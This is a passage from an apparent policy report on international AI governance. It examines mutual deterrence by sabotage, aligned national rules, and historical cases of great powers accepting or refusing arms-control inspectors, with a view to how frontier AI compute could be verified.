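Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in 2025 that states will restrain each other without any treaty, through what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to dominate every rival, so its rivals would act before it finished building the technology. They might start by covertly sabotaging training runs, move on to open cyberattacks and finally destroy data centres. A government that expected this response would have less reason to seek sole control.

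*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default. The standoff needs no signatures, Senate vote or foreign inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the targets are vulnerable because frontier data centres are too large and too hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

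Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state strikes before its rival's project is complete, so it has to know how far the project has got. Hendrycks and his co-authors name as the main trigger an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. To detect one in advance, each side would watch the other's chips, data centres and leading scientists.

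Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much as hardware and are harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American policymakers in January 2025. Arnold fears that if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, Washington might attack, mistaking this for a race. He also fears that if American spies missed a breakthrough, China might win before anyone could respond. He adds that spying on a project to judge its progress is hard to tell apart from stealing its secrets, so the spying could itself cause a crisis.

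The trigger is also hard to define. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), AI will take over research in small steps, and no single step will clearly justify an attack. That objection has grown stronger as AI has taken on more of the research at leading companies. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tried to find out. But everyone would notice a power outage, while outsiders might not notice research going from mostly to fully automated.

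Sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI points out that developers can return to a saved copy of a model, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In a small number of tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues had earlier argued that a state that stops voluntarily loses its project anyway, so the threat of losing it to sabotage adds little reason to stop.

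The illustrative model from the earlier sections can show how much this last point matters. Suppose one state makes a bid for dominance while its rival holds back. With probability *m*, the rival finds the project and disables it, which costs the bidder *C* in damage. Otherwise the bidder wins a prize *W* but runs a risk *d* of a disaster that costs it *D*. Holding back is better when:

(1−*m*)(*W* − *dD*) < *mC*

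Suppose *W* is 10, *D* is 100 and *d* is 5%, so that an undisturbed bid is worth 5. If sabotage does no damage beyond ending the project, *C* is zero and the threat deters nobody, however likely the sabotage is to work. If sabotage works 40% of the time, *C* must be above 7.5, three-quarters of the value of winning, for the threat to deter. If it works 80% of the time, *C* only has to be above 1.25. So when sabotage often fails, the threat has to include heavy damage to things other than the project, and MIRI considers that kind of threat much more likely to escalate.

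Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats help even against a state determined to race. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money and time, and a threat aimed at the riskiest methods may push developers towards safer ones. They also think rivals would come to want inspections, since a government that can show what its data centres are doing is less likely to be attacked by mistake. MIRI finds the argument circular, because a state would need a credible threat to obtain inspections and inspections to know when to carry it out. MIRI would set the limit earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can watch more easily, though this would also delay some of AI's benefits.

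### National rules that match

Countries often coordinate without international inspectors. Central bankers agree on how much capital banks should hold, for example, and each government enforces the standard at home. For AI, governments could require similar tests before release and accept each other's results, so a company with a certificate from London would not need another from Tokyo. Foreign officials might see the test results but would not need to see the model, and each legislature could still change its own law.

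Emery-Xu and colleagues think such an arrangement could begin with the few countries where AI research is concentrated and serve as "stepping stones" to something broader. Governments could draw in other countries by making access to their markets conditional on compliance, as they do in civil aviation, shipping and parts of finance. An exchange of testing practices like the one Bessent expected would be an early step between the two rivals.

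Such rules are least effective against military competition, which is what worries governments most. They are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and legislators often exempt national security from them. A government might also let its developers cut corners if it could gain by doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare restricting only one's own country to hoping that unilateral disarmament will bring world peace. Mutual recognition is also much easier between Britain and Japan than between the United States and China.

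Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that national standards may depend on a non-proliferation regime. Under such a regime, a few powers would keep the technology, agree on how to use it, deny it to everyone else and share some of the economic benefits. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this is the only multilateral option for powerful military technologies that has a strong historical precedent. It appeals to great powers because it protects their position and largely spares them inspection, but excluded countries would have good reason to resent it.

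### Comparison with a global agency

| Arrangement | Who must consent | What outsiders may see | Who has little or no voice | What follows a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global agency | The United States, China and other countries with large clusters | What the treaty opens to international staff | Small states, if the great powers hold vetoes | The agency reports it and governments decide what to do |
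| Direct inspection | The United States and China | Declared sites, seen by the rival's officials | Every other country | The two bargain, or the deal collapses |
| Joint monopoly | The states and chip suppliers whose chips it needs | The joint project, and whether large clusters exist elsewhere | States outside its governing body | Members cut off chips or use force |
| Sabotage | Nobody | What spies and satellites can find | States unable to carry out or resist sabotage | Sabotage, perhaps followed by retaliation |
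| Aligned national rules | Each government, for its own companies | Mostly test results | Countries without frontier AI | The home government enforces its law, and others may close their markets |

Of the alternatives, direct inspection between the United States and China could most easily lead to an agency. An international staff could take over the definitions and instruments that the two countries' officials were already using. The two governments would also have reason to include other countries as large computing clusters appeared elsewhere, since Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might find international inspectors easier to accept than American or Chinese ones. But both governments might be satisfied with a private arrangement and see no point in giving other countries votes.

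Aligned rules would supply the standards that inspectors need, and Belfield proposes building his agency on them. But they could also split the world into blocs, since China might put more effort into its own if American allies shared standards and withheld chips from outsiders. A joint monopoly would need some inspectors from the start to check that nobody else had a large cluster, so it is better seen as a more demanding kind of agency than as a replacement for one. A monopoly without China would make a global agency much less likely.

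Deterrence could lead states towards inspection or away from it. Hendrycks and Khoja see it as a route to verification, but it works only while data centres remain visible and vulnerable, and a government that feared sabotage would want to hide, scatter and harden them. Mazarr recommends these measures, together with formal promises by both countries not to strike first. He argues that Cold War deterrence was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by attacking first. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also call for a more resilient AI industry, so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own technological progress. Their approach would probably make war less tempting, but inspectors would struggle to find clusters that a state had scattered and concealed. A government could disperse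 its data centres and still declare every one of them, but it would worry that an attacker could use the declaration to choose targets.

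## When great powers have accepted or refused inspectors

The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, but in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors live outside one of its missile factories. People who expect great powers to refuse inspection of AI often cite the first case, while those who expect them to accept it tend to cite the second. The Soviet Union was a secretive one-party state in both years, so its political system alone cannot explain the change.

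The cases also differ in what each side asked for. On the ladder of powers, rung 3 is remote monitoring, rung 4 is routine visits, rung 5 is challenge inspections, rung 6 is orders to halt, and rung 7 is ownership of the technology.

### The plan for a single owner of atomic energy

In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) asked other countries to entrust atomic technology to an International Atomic Development Authority. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time, and Bernard Baruch, a financier, represented it on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. The Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Member countries would have to give its staff free access. If a member cheated, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States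 would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. The plan was at rung 7 and included most of the lower rungs.

Baruch had insisted on the punishments himself. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan, which he built on, had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council would oversee the system, with its permanent members keeping their vetoes. The Americans would have given up their bombs before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building some. Baruch's plan also favored one side. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control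 of Powerful Technology*, point out that it began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets while the United States revealed nothing. The United States could then have quit partway through without losing much.

In 1946 Moscow was willing to propose international inspection. That October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned his superiors that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with "special inspection bodies", and Stalin agreed within two days. The cables appear in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not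 have given it up. A government can endorse international inspection publicly while intending to admit no inspectors, so any government's friendly statements about inspecting AI should be treated with caution.

The commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

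Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed for any of several reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, their interests conflicted around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also think the veto, the issue Baruch fought hardest over, probably had little strategic value, since the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war. The case is good evidence that a country will not hand over a decisive technology to a body it expects its rival to dominate, but much weaker evidence about whether that country would let inspectors count things in its factories.

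### Three inspections or seven

The talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in earnest in 1958, dealt much more directly with inspection. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer and agreed on a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. They also agreed that instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so people would sometimes have to inspect the site. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes how the talks then stalled over who would carry out the inspections, how often and on whose authority.

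TIME's *Test Ban Chronology* (1963) and the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII* show how the two sides bargained over how many inspections to allow each year.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | No new figure | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Ready to leave out underground tests | 0 |

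The figures for December 1962 come from a misunderstanding. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then wrote to President Kennedy accepting an "offer" of two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten, and his aide confirmed this.

The two sides were only four inspections apart, but they also disagreed about how large an area inspectors could search, which nationalities could serve and what kind of tremor would justify a visit. More fundamentally, Khrushchev objected that more than three visits a year would amount to spying, and that the American system would subject Soviet defence "to the will of a third party". For a time Moscow wanted a veto over everything the system did, and then a three-person directorate that could act only by unanimous agreement.

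Washington's offers were not always sincere either. In 1962, Britain drafted a plan with fewer inspections. Kennedy was fairly sure Moscow would refuse it, and he considered supporting it so that the Soviets would take the blame.

Both sides looked for technical substitutes for on-site inspection. Soviet and American scientists endorsed sealed automatic earthquake recorders ("black boxes") in September 1962, and Khrushchev welcomed the idea. Kennedy replied that the two or three stations Khrushchev had in mind were far too few, and Kennedy's science adviser told him that adding more would still not remove the need for visits. American underground tests had shown that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. Better instruments might have resolved the disagreement. People now have similar hopes that meters and chip-level devices could replace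 some visits by AI inspectors.

In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev told the Western negotiators in Moscow that he would permit no inspections. They turned to a narrower treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect a violation from outside the other's territory. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The negotiators finished within ten days, and the US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

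The treaty does not reach even the lowest rung of the ladder. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop weapons development. By August, the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission were preparing a series of larger underground tests. If Washington and Beijing could not agree on inspectors for AI, they might likewise limit only what satellites can see, such as the largest new data centres, and let everything less visible continue.

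### How Moscow came to admit inspectors

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, his government agreed that other countries could inspect military activities on Soviet territory and that it could not refuse them. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had once offered.

The INF Treaty on medium-range missiles followed in December 1987. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it, about two-thirds of them Soviet. The United States stationed thirty inspectors beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Soviet Union stationed a team beside a Hercules company plant in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount. Votkinsk was worth watching because it still assembled a permitted long-range missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Each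 country could also make short-notice visits to sites on an agreed list, up to 20 a year at first and fewer later.

The United States had originally asked for much more, including the right to inspect any suspected site, but it dropped that demand in August 1987, after Moscow had become willing to consider it. Part of the reason was that banning the whole class of missiles had made verification simpler, but American intelligence agencies and defence companies had also realised that Soviet inspectors would be entitled to visit them. A government can safely demand intrusive inspection while it expects the other side to refuse, so past American proposals, including Baruch's, are weaker evidence of what Washington would accept in return.

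START I extended this kind of inspection to long-range nuclear weapons in 1991. New START, its successor, took effect in 2011 and capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, in which its inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Together, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they stopped because of the pandemic.

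Russia did not let the inspectors back in. It suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded with countermeasures, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending nearly half a century of arms-control treaties between the two countries, according to Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026). Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year. Trump declined and said he wanted a new treaty with talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

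Accounts from that month differ on what might follow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) cited encouraging reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) reported no active negotiations and no coherent American plan.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will move around one another's territory in the near future. It proposes that governments verify the next arms control agreements with satellites and other remote sensing, and make their forces easier to observe. Even without inspectors in Russia, the United States could still judge that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might briefly have exceeded it by a small number. However, satellites cannot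 see a training run inside a data centre as they can a missile silo.

The same analysis explains why inspection became harder to sustain. For decades Washington and Moscow kept nuclear negotiations separate from their other disputes. Russia now refuses to do so, and China seems to take a similar view. In 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. AI inspectors in China could expect to lose access after a crisis over Taiwan, even if both governments had kept every promise about AI.

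### Inspection with exceptions

Great powers have accepted inspectors from international agencies as well, mostly on terms that left the most sensitive places to their own discretion.

In the 1960s the United States wanted other countries to accept IAEA safeguards. West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries while their American competitors were not inspected. President Lyndon Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to let inspectors into American nuclear plants too, except those with direct significance for national security. The other four nuclear-weapon states made their own offers, and the last of the five agreements, China's, took effect in 1989.

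Under these agreements, a government lists the facilities it is willing to open and can later remove any of them. The IAEA chooses which listed facilities to visit, so the agreements reach rung 4 only for sites the government has chosen to include. The inspections can reassure other countries about fair treatment, but they were not designed to show that a nuclear-weapon state has stopped making weapons, and they cannot do so. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it treats nuclear-weapon states and other countries unequally, and built its own bomb.

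An AI agency could copy the arrangement quickly. Washington and Beijing might each offer a few commercial data centres for inspection. Inspectors would gain experience there, but neither government would learn much about whether the other was racing to build advanced AI.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, goes further by giving no member the right to refuse a challenge inspection. The United States, Russia and China are all members, so on paper they have accepted rung 5.

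The US Congress accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention with exceptions. The 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president deny any inspection that may threaten national security, though the treaty does not permit such refusals. The law also bars inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad. Critics warned that other countries would claim the same exceptions.

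Nobody knows whether a president would use the power, because no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and the end of 2024. A government may hesitate to accuse a state with a powerful ally, reveal the intelligence behind its suspicion, or risk looking foolish if inspectors find nothing. The great powers have thus agreed to rung 5 without having had to undergo a challenge inspection.

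The treaty also has managed-access rules, which let a host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. This works because inspectors are looking for chemicals, which remain in the pipes when the computers are off. AI inspectors would have to learn what the computers were doing, so negotiators could not copy the rules unchanged.

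American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because its members must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out. Manufacturers that might have lobbied against inspections would have lost customers if the Senate had rejected the treaty. Belfield's proposed agreement on AI chips relies on a similar incentive.

### Two American refusals

The U.S. Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The treaty resolves the old dispute over inspections by letting any party request one, which goes ahead if at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017), inspectors must arrive within six days of the request, and the inspected country cannot deny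 them access to the suspected site.

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, leaving it 19 votes short of the required two-thirds. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* (1999), opponents mainly doubted that the United States could detect small secret tests abroad or keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Military leaders answered that tests too small to detect would not matter much. The directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories supported the treaty only if a costly programme for maintaining the weapons received full funding.

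A supporter quoted in the Congressional Record argued that no verification would be absolute, and that the Senate should ask whether the country was safer with the treaty or without it. Most Republicans had already decided against the treaty, and their leader, confident of winning, agreed to a vote after only 18 hours of floor debate. Although 62 senators had said in a letter that they would prefer to delay the vote, a few conservative senators blocked a later attempt to postpone it. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

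Khrushchev objected that verification would reveal too much about his own country, while the main objection in 1999 was that it would reveal too little about other countries. An AI treaty could face both objections. If negotiators weakened the inspections to satisfy the companies and the intelligence agencies, they would give senators who distrusted China a better reason to vote no.

Party politics also mattered. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) says that the treaties with Moscow won bipartisan support. The test ban did not, although it required less of the United States, which had already stopped testing in 1992.

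The treaty has still not taken effect, so no country can demand an inspection under it. According to the Arms Control Association, it still needs ratification by nine of the 44 countries required, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. But the treaty's network of monitoring stations has been running for years, including in all three of those countries. Their governments have tolerated monitoring stations (rung 3) while withholding consent to inspections on demand (rung 5), which suggests that monitoring can begin long before governments are ready to accept inspectors.

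The second refusal came from the executive branch. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification measures, and in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add some. The draft had reached 218 pages when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July 2001. He said no amendment could save it, according to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer.

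Mahley's central argument was that biological weapons inspectors would have too many sites to cover. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic, corrosive and expensive to make on a small scale, so they come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. Inspectors can visit these plants regularly, and an undeclared one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that the list was always changing. Inspectors could visit only a small sample, mostly in countries that were unlikely to be cheating.

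He also said that the United States had the most to lose because it had the largest declared biological defence programme. Visits could expose that work and American companies' commercial secrets. Rivals could also make false accusations that a company could disprove only by revealing even more.

Mahley's argument is partly self-serving, since the biggest programme is also the one that other countries would most want to inspect. Other countries also made the talks difficult. He complained that some delegations wanted to delete protections for companies' secrets and abolish export controls once the protocol took effect. The negotiations might have failed even without him. But his comparison of chemistry with biology is useful for judging AI. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips resembles a chemical plant because it is expensive, uses a lot of power and is hard to mistake for anything else.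 If better methods let developers train dangerous models on a few hundred chips, AI would be more like biology, and the objections of 2001 would apply almost unchanged.

### China's record

China has accepted inspectors from international bodies but has never agreed to let the United States inspect its military sites. It has an agreement with the IAEA and brought an Additional Protocol into force in 2002, seven years before the United States did. That protocol is narrower in scope than the version for states without nuclear weapons. China's chemical plants receive the same routine inspections as American ones.

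China has been wary of inspections prompted by another country's suspicions. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, a search in Saudi Arabia with American experts present found none, and the United States did not apologise. Three years later, in the final weeks of the test-ban negotiations, China argued that a simple majority should not be enough to send inspectors into a country. It settled with the United States on 30 votes out of 51. The two governments have therefore already agreed on a voting threshold for challenge inspections, although neither has ratified the treaty that contains it.

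China has refused to discuss limits on its nuclear weapons. On the day New START expired, its Foreign Ministry said that Chinese forces were "by no means at the same level" as American or Russian ones, so China would not join disarmament talks for the time being. Khrushchev's Soviet Union had also resisted inspection while it was behind. Secrecy protects a smaller arsenal, because an enemy that knew where every missile was might be able to destroy them all. This argument applies less well to AI, because Chinese developers are months behind American ones and sell many of their models openly. But a government that had far fewer chips than its rival might still prefer to keep the number secret.

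China has accepted bilateral or regional inspection in other settings. In 1997 it signed a treaty with Russia and three Central Asian states that limits troops near their shared borders and lets the parties inspect one another there. In 2022, after refusing for more than a decade, it let American regulators examine Chinese companies' audit files in Hong Kong. Congress had passed a law that would have removed these companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing. Audit files are much less sensitive than the records of a frontier training run, but the episode shows that China will open confidential papers to American officials when refusing would hurt it enough.

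A team of Chinese and Western researchers has begun to study what past cooperation implies for AI. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let the United States and China cooperate on more risks. They add that some possible methods are more mature than others, and that finding ones both sides accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

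### Two-party treaties and global ones

In 2026 several teams looked for patterns across a larger set of treaties, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. One team, which met at an AI safety hackathon and described its results in a forum post, coded 128 arms-control agreements for how much authority they gave parties to see and inspect, how heavy a reporting and compliance burden they imposed, and how far a party could challenge a finding against it. Authority and burden rose almost together, while the power to challenge findings lagged behind.

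The team then compared treaties between two parties with treaties among many. The two-party treaties had more inspection and heavier obligations, while the larger ones gave members more opportunity to consult one another but weaker powers to inspect. If the pattern held for AI, a global agency might gain members by demanding less of them, and the United States and China might learn more about each other from a two-party treaty.

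The coding measures what treaties provide for, which can differ from how they work in practice. The forum post acknowledges that the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild by this measure, although it places most of the inspection burden on countries without nuclear weapons. A hackathon also leaves little time to check how consistently people coded the texts.

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from the same database, and its more detailed figures support part of the finding but complicate the rest. The parties themselves did the checking in 58 of 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, while international bodies did it in almost half of those in treaties among many states. The parties' own inspectors tended to have detailed access to particular items, such as a missile, and international inspectors had broader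 access to whole areas, so neither kind of access is simply deeper than the other. A government would want detailed access to items to count the chips in a known hall, but it would need access to an area to find a hall that nobody had declared.

Chennery and colleagues also found that international bodies carried out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they ran only 21% of all the mechanisms. If challenges had been spread evenly, international bodies would have carried out about three. Thirteen cases are too few for much confidence, but the result makes sense because a country facing an accusation is more likely to trust a neutral inspector than its accuser. By contrast, Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with other parties' satellites and similar means of surveillance come from two-party treaties.

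The database includes only agreements that states concluded, so it omits the Baruch Plan and the bioweapons protocol. These studies can therefore show which inspections governments accept when they reach an agreement, but not how often they refuse inspections.

### Conditions that recur

The table compares refusals and acceptances. "Parity" refers to whether the main rivals were roughly level in the technology concerned, and "sites" refers to whether inspectors could have made a fairly complete list of the relevant places.

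| Case | Highest rung proposed | Outcome | Same terms for rivals? | Parity? | Sites easy to list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | 7 | Soviet Union refused | No | No | Partly |
| Test-ban talks, 1958–63 | 5 | Soviet Union refused | Yes | No | No |
| IAEA offers, 1967–89 | 4 | All five nuclear powers accepted | Yes, among the five | No | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 5, reduced to 4 | Both accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
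| START I and New START | 4 | Both accepted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 5 | Accepted, with American exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test ban in the US Senate, 1999 | 5 | Senate refused | Yes | With Russia only | No |
| Bioweapons protocol, 2001 | 5 | United States refused | Yes | No | No |

Rivals accepted inspectors only when the same terms applied to each of them. Such reciprocity seems to be necessary, but it was not enough, since three of the four refused proposals were also reciprocal. An AI agency that gave great powers the privileges they have under the IAEA could meet this requirement while checking very little.

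The treaties between Washington and Moscow fit the idea that rivals accept inspection when they are at parity. The Soviet Union refused inspection when it was behind and accepted it after it had caught up. The United States refused inspection in 2001, when it was ahead. The IAEA agreements are an exception because they do not limit anyone's weapons, so a state could join whether it was ahead or behind. Parity between the United States and China would therefore matter most for an AI treaty that capped development and least for one that only checked safety practices.

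Every time great powers have accepted inspectors, they have made exceptions for sensitive places. Inspectors could watch the gate at Votkinsk but not the assembly line, and in nuclear powers the IAEA visits only the sites they offer. The failed bioweapons protocol also had exceptions, and Mahley objected that they protected too little and let cheats hide too much. Exceptions help when the forbidden activity is physically separate from the secrets, but in AI both can be on the same chips.

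A change of leader probably mattered more than anything else in 1987. Gorbachev accepted much the same American demand for inspections that Khrushchev had refused. He had economic reasons to end the arms race, and the Chernobyl disaster had made nuclear danger more vivid to him. But a new leader can also make agreement less likely. The United States stopped supporting the bioweapons talks six months after George W. Bush took office, although American negotiators had raised many of the same objections since 1995. Leadership is also the hardest condition to forecast. Few people in 1980 expected a Soviet leader like Gorbachev.

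How easily sites could be listed best explains whether governments accepted inspectors. They accepted them for missile plants, reactors and chemical works, and refused them where a violation could have happened under any mountain or in any laboratory. This is encouraging for the largest AI clusters, which are also easy to list. But this explanation was chosen after the outcomes were known, and with eight cases and several possible explanations, at least one is likely to fit by luck.

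There are too few cases to estimate a probability. Four acceptances in eight attempts would leave the underlying rate anywhere between about 16% and 84%, with 95% confidence, even if the cases were independent. They are not, since START grew out of the INF Treaty and the 1999 vote grew out of the 1958 talks. The rate also depends on which cases are counted. In 1959, while deadlocked over test inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Antarctic Treaty that each could inspect any station in Antarctica at any time. Including that treaty would raise the rate, but neither country had any weapons in Antarctica to hide.

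Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation for similar reasons, and recommend studying how decision-makers reasoned rather than relying on the outcome. They think AI is harder to verify than the early atomic bomb was, which would make consent harder to get. But they note that today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and have more compatible economic systems.

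The cases are more useful for testing sweeping claims. The United States, Russia and China have all admitted foreign inspectors to sites they cared about, so the claim that great powers never do is wrong. None of them has let an international body order it to stop developing a technology or take the technology over. No precedent therefore supports a forecast that they would accept rungs 6 or 7 for AI. Several support a forecast that they would accept rung 4 at large declared data centres, but most of these were arrangements between two countries that had already built as many of the weapons in question as they wanted.

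## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Great powers have mostly admitted inspectors to places where the inspectors could count things without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Each side needs enough monitoring to catch the other cheating, but an enemy can use the same monitoring to learn where to strike, which weapons work badly or whom to recruit as a spy. If detecting cheating requires more access than the host can safely give, both sides keep arming, even though an agreement would leave both better off.

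Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, and this failure contributed to the war of 2003. A government that turns AI inspectors away might likewise be protecting something other than a forbidden project.

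Coe and Vaynman found the same problem in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with the Iraq case, these races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Because Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study, the cases are stronger evidence that the problem is common than that it is usually the main obstacle.

### A floor and a ceiling

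In their model, one state may arm in secret while another watches it. If future gains count as much as present ones, the watched state keeps its word when:

[*λ* + (1−*λ*)*τ*]*R* ≥ *λG* − *k*

- *λ* is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given period.
- *τ* is the chance that monitors detect the project in that period.
- *R* is the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out.
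- *G* is what the cheat gains from success, compared with being caught.
- *k* is the cost of the project.

With invented values of 20 for *R*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the required detection rate is about 17% if a project has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, and about 79% if the chance is 30%. Monitors therefore have to be much better at detecting cheating when a cheat can finish quickly, as many people fear could happen with AI.

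Access also has an upper limit. The watching state must not learn so much that it would rather attack, or use its new knowledge to race, than keep the agreement. The model in the earlier section on refusal treated detection and exposed secrets as separate quantities, but in practice more access usually increases both. An agreement is possible only if the minimum access needed to detect violations is below the upper limit.

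Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This explains why so much research on AI verification looks for ways to confirm claims about a model without seeing it. But Coe and Vaynman's result assumes that restraint spares both sides the burden of arming or war. Some nuclear agreements rested on both sides accepting parity, and War on the Rocks cautions that this acceptance may be missing from an AI race that could end in a lasting monopoly.

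Checking compliance without exposing secrets is hardest when a weapon is small, quick to deploy and similar to civilian equipment, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are easy to recognise, with cyberweapons. AI has features of both, because a large computing cluster is easy to spot but the work it does is hard to see.

Inspecting AI also carries a risk that inspecting missiles did not. A Soviet inspector who memorised the layout of an American missile plant still had no missile. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which fit on a few storage drives, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors who leaked the weights would spread the technology the treaty was meant to control.

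### Four things to check

Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and three co-authors review the available tools in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews. They consider only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for months. A state first declares its chips and how it has used them, and inspectors then check four things.

| Question | How a state could cheat | Tools that could catch it |
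|---|---|---|
| Did the chips do the declared work? | It reports a weather simulation but trains a model | Repeating part of the work, taps on cables, certificates from chips |
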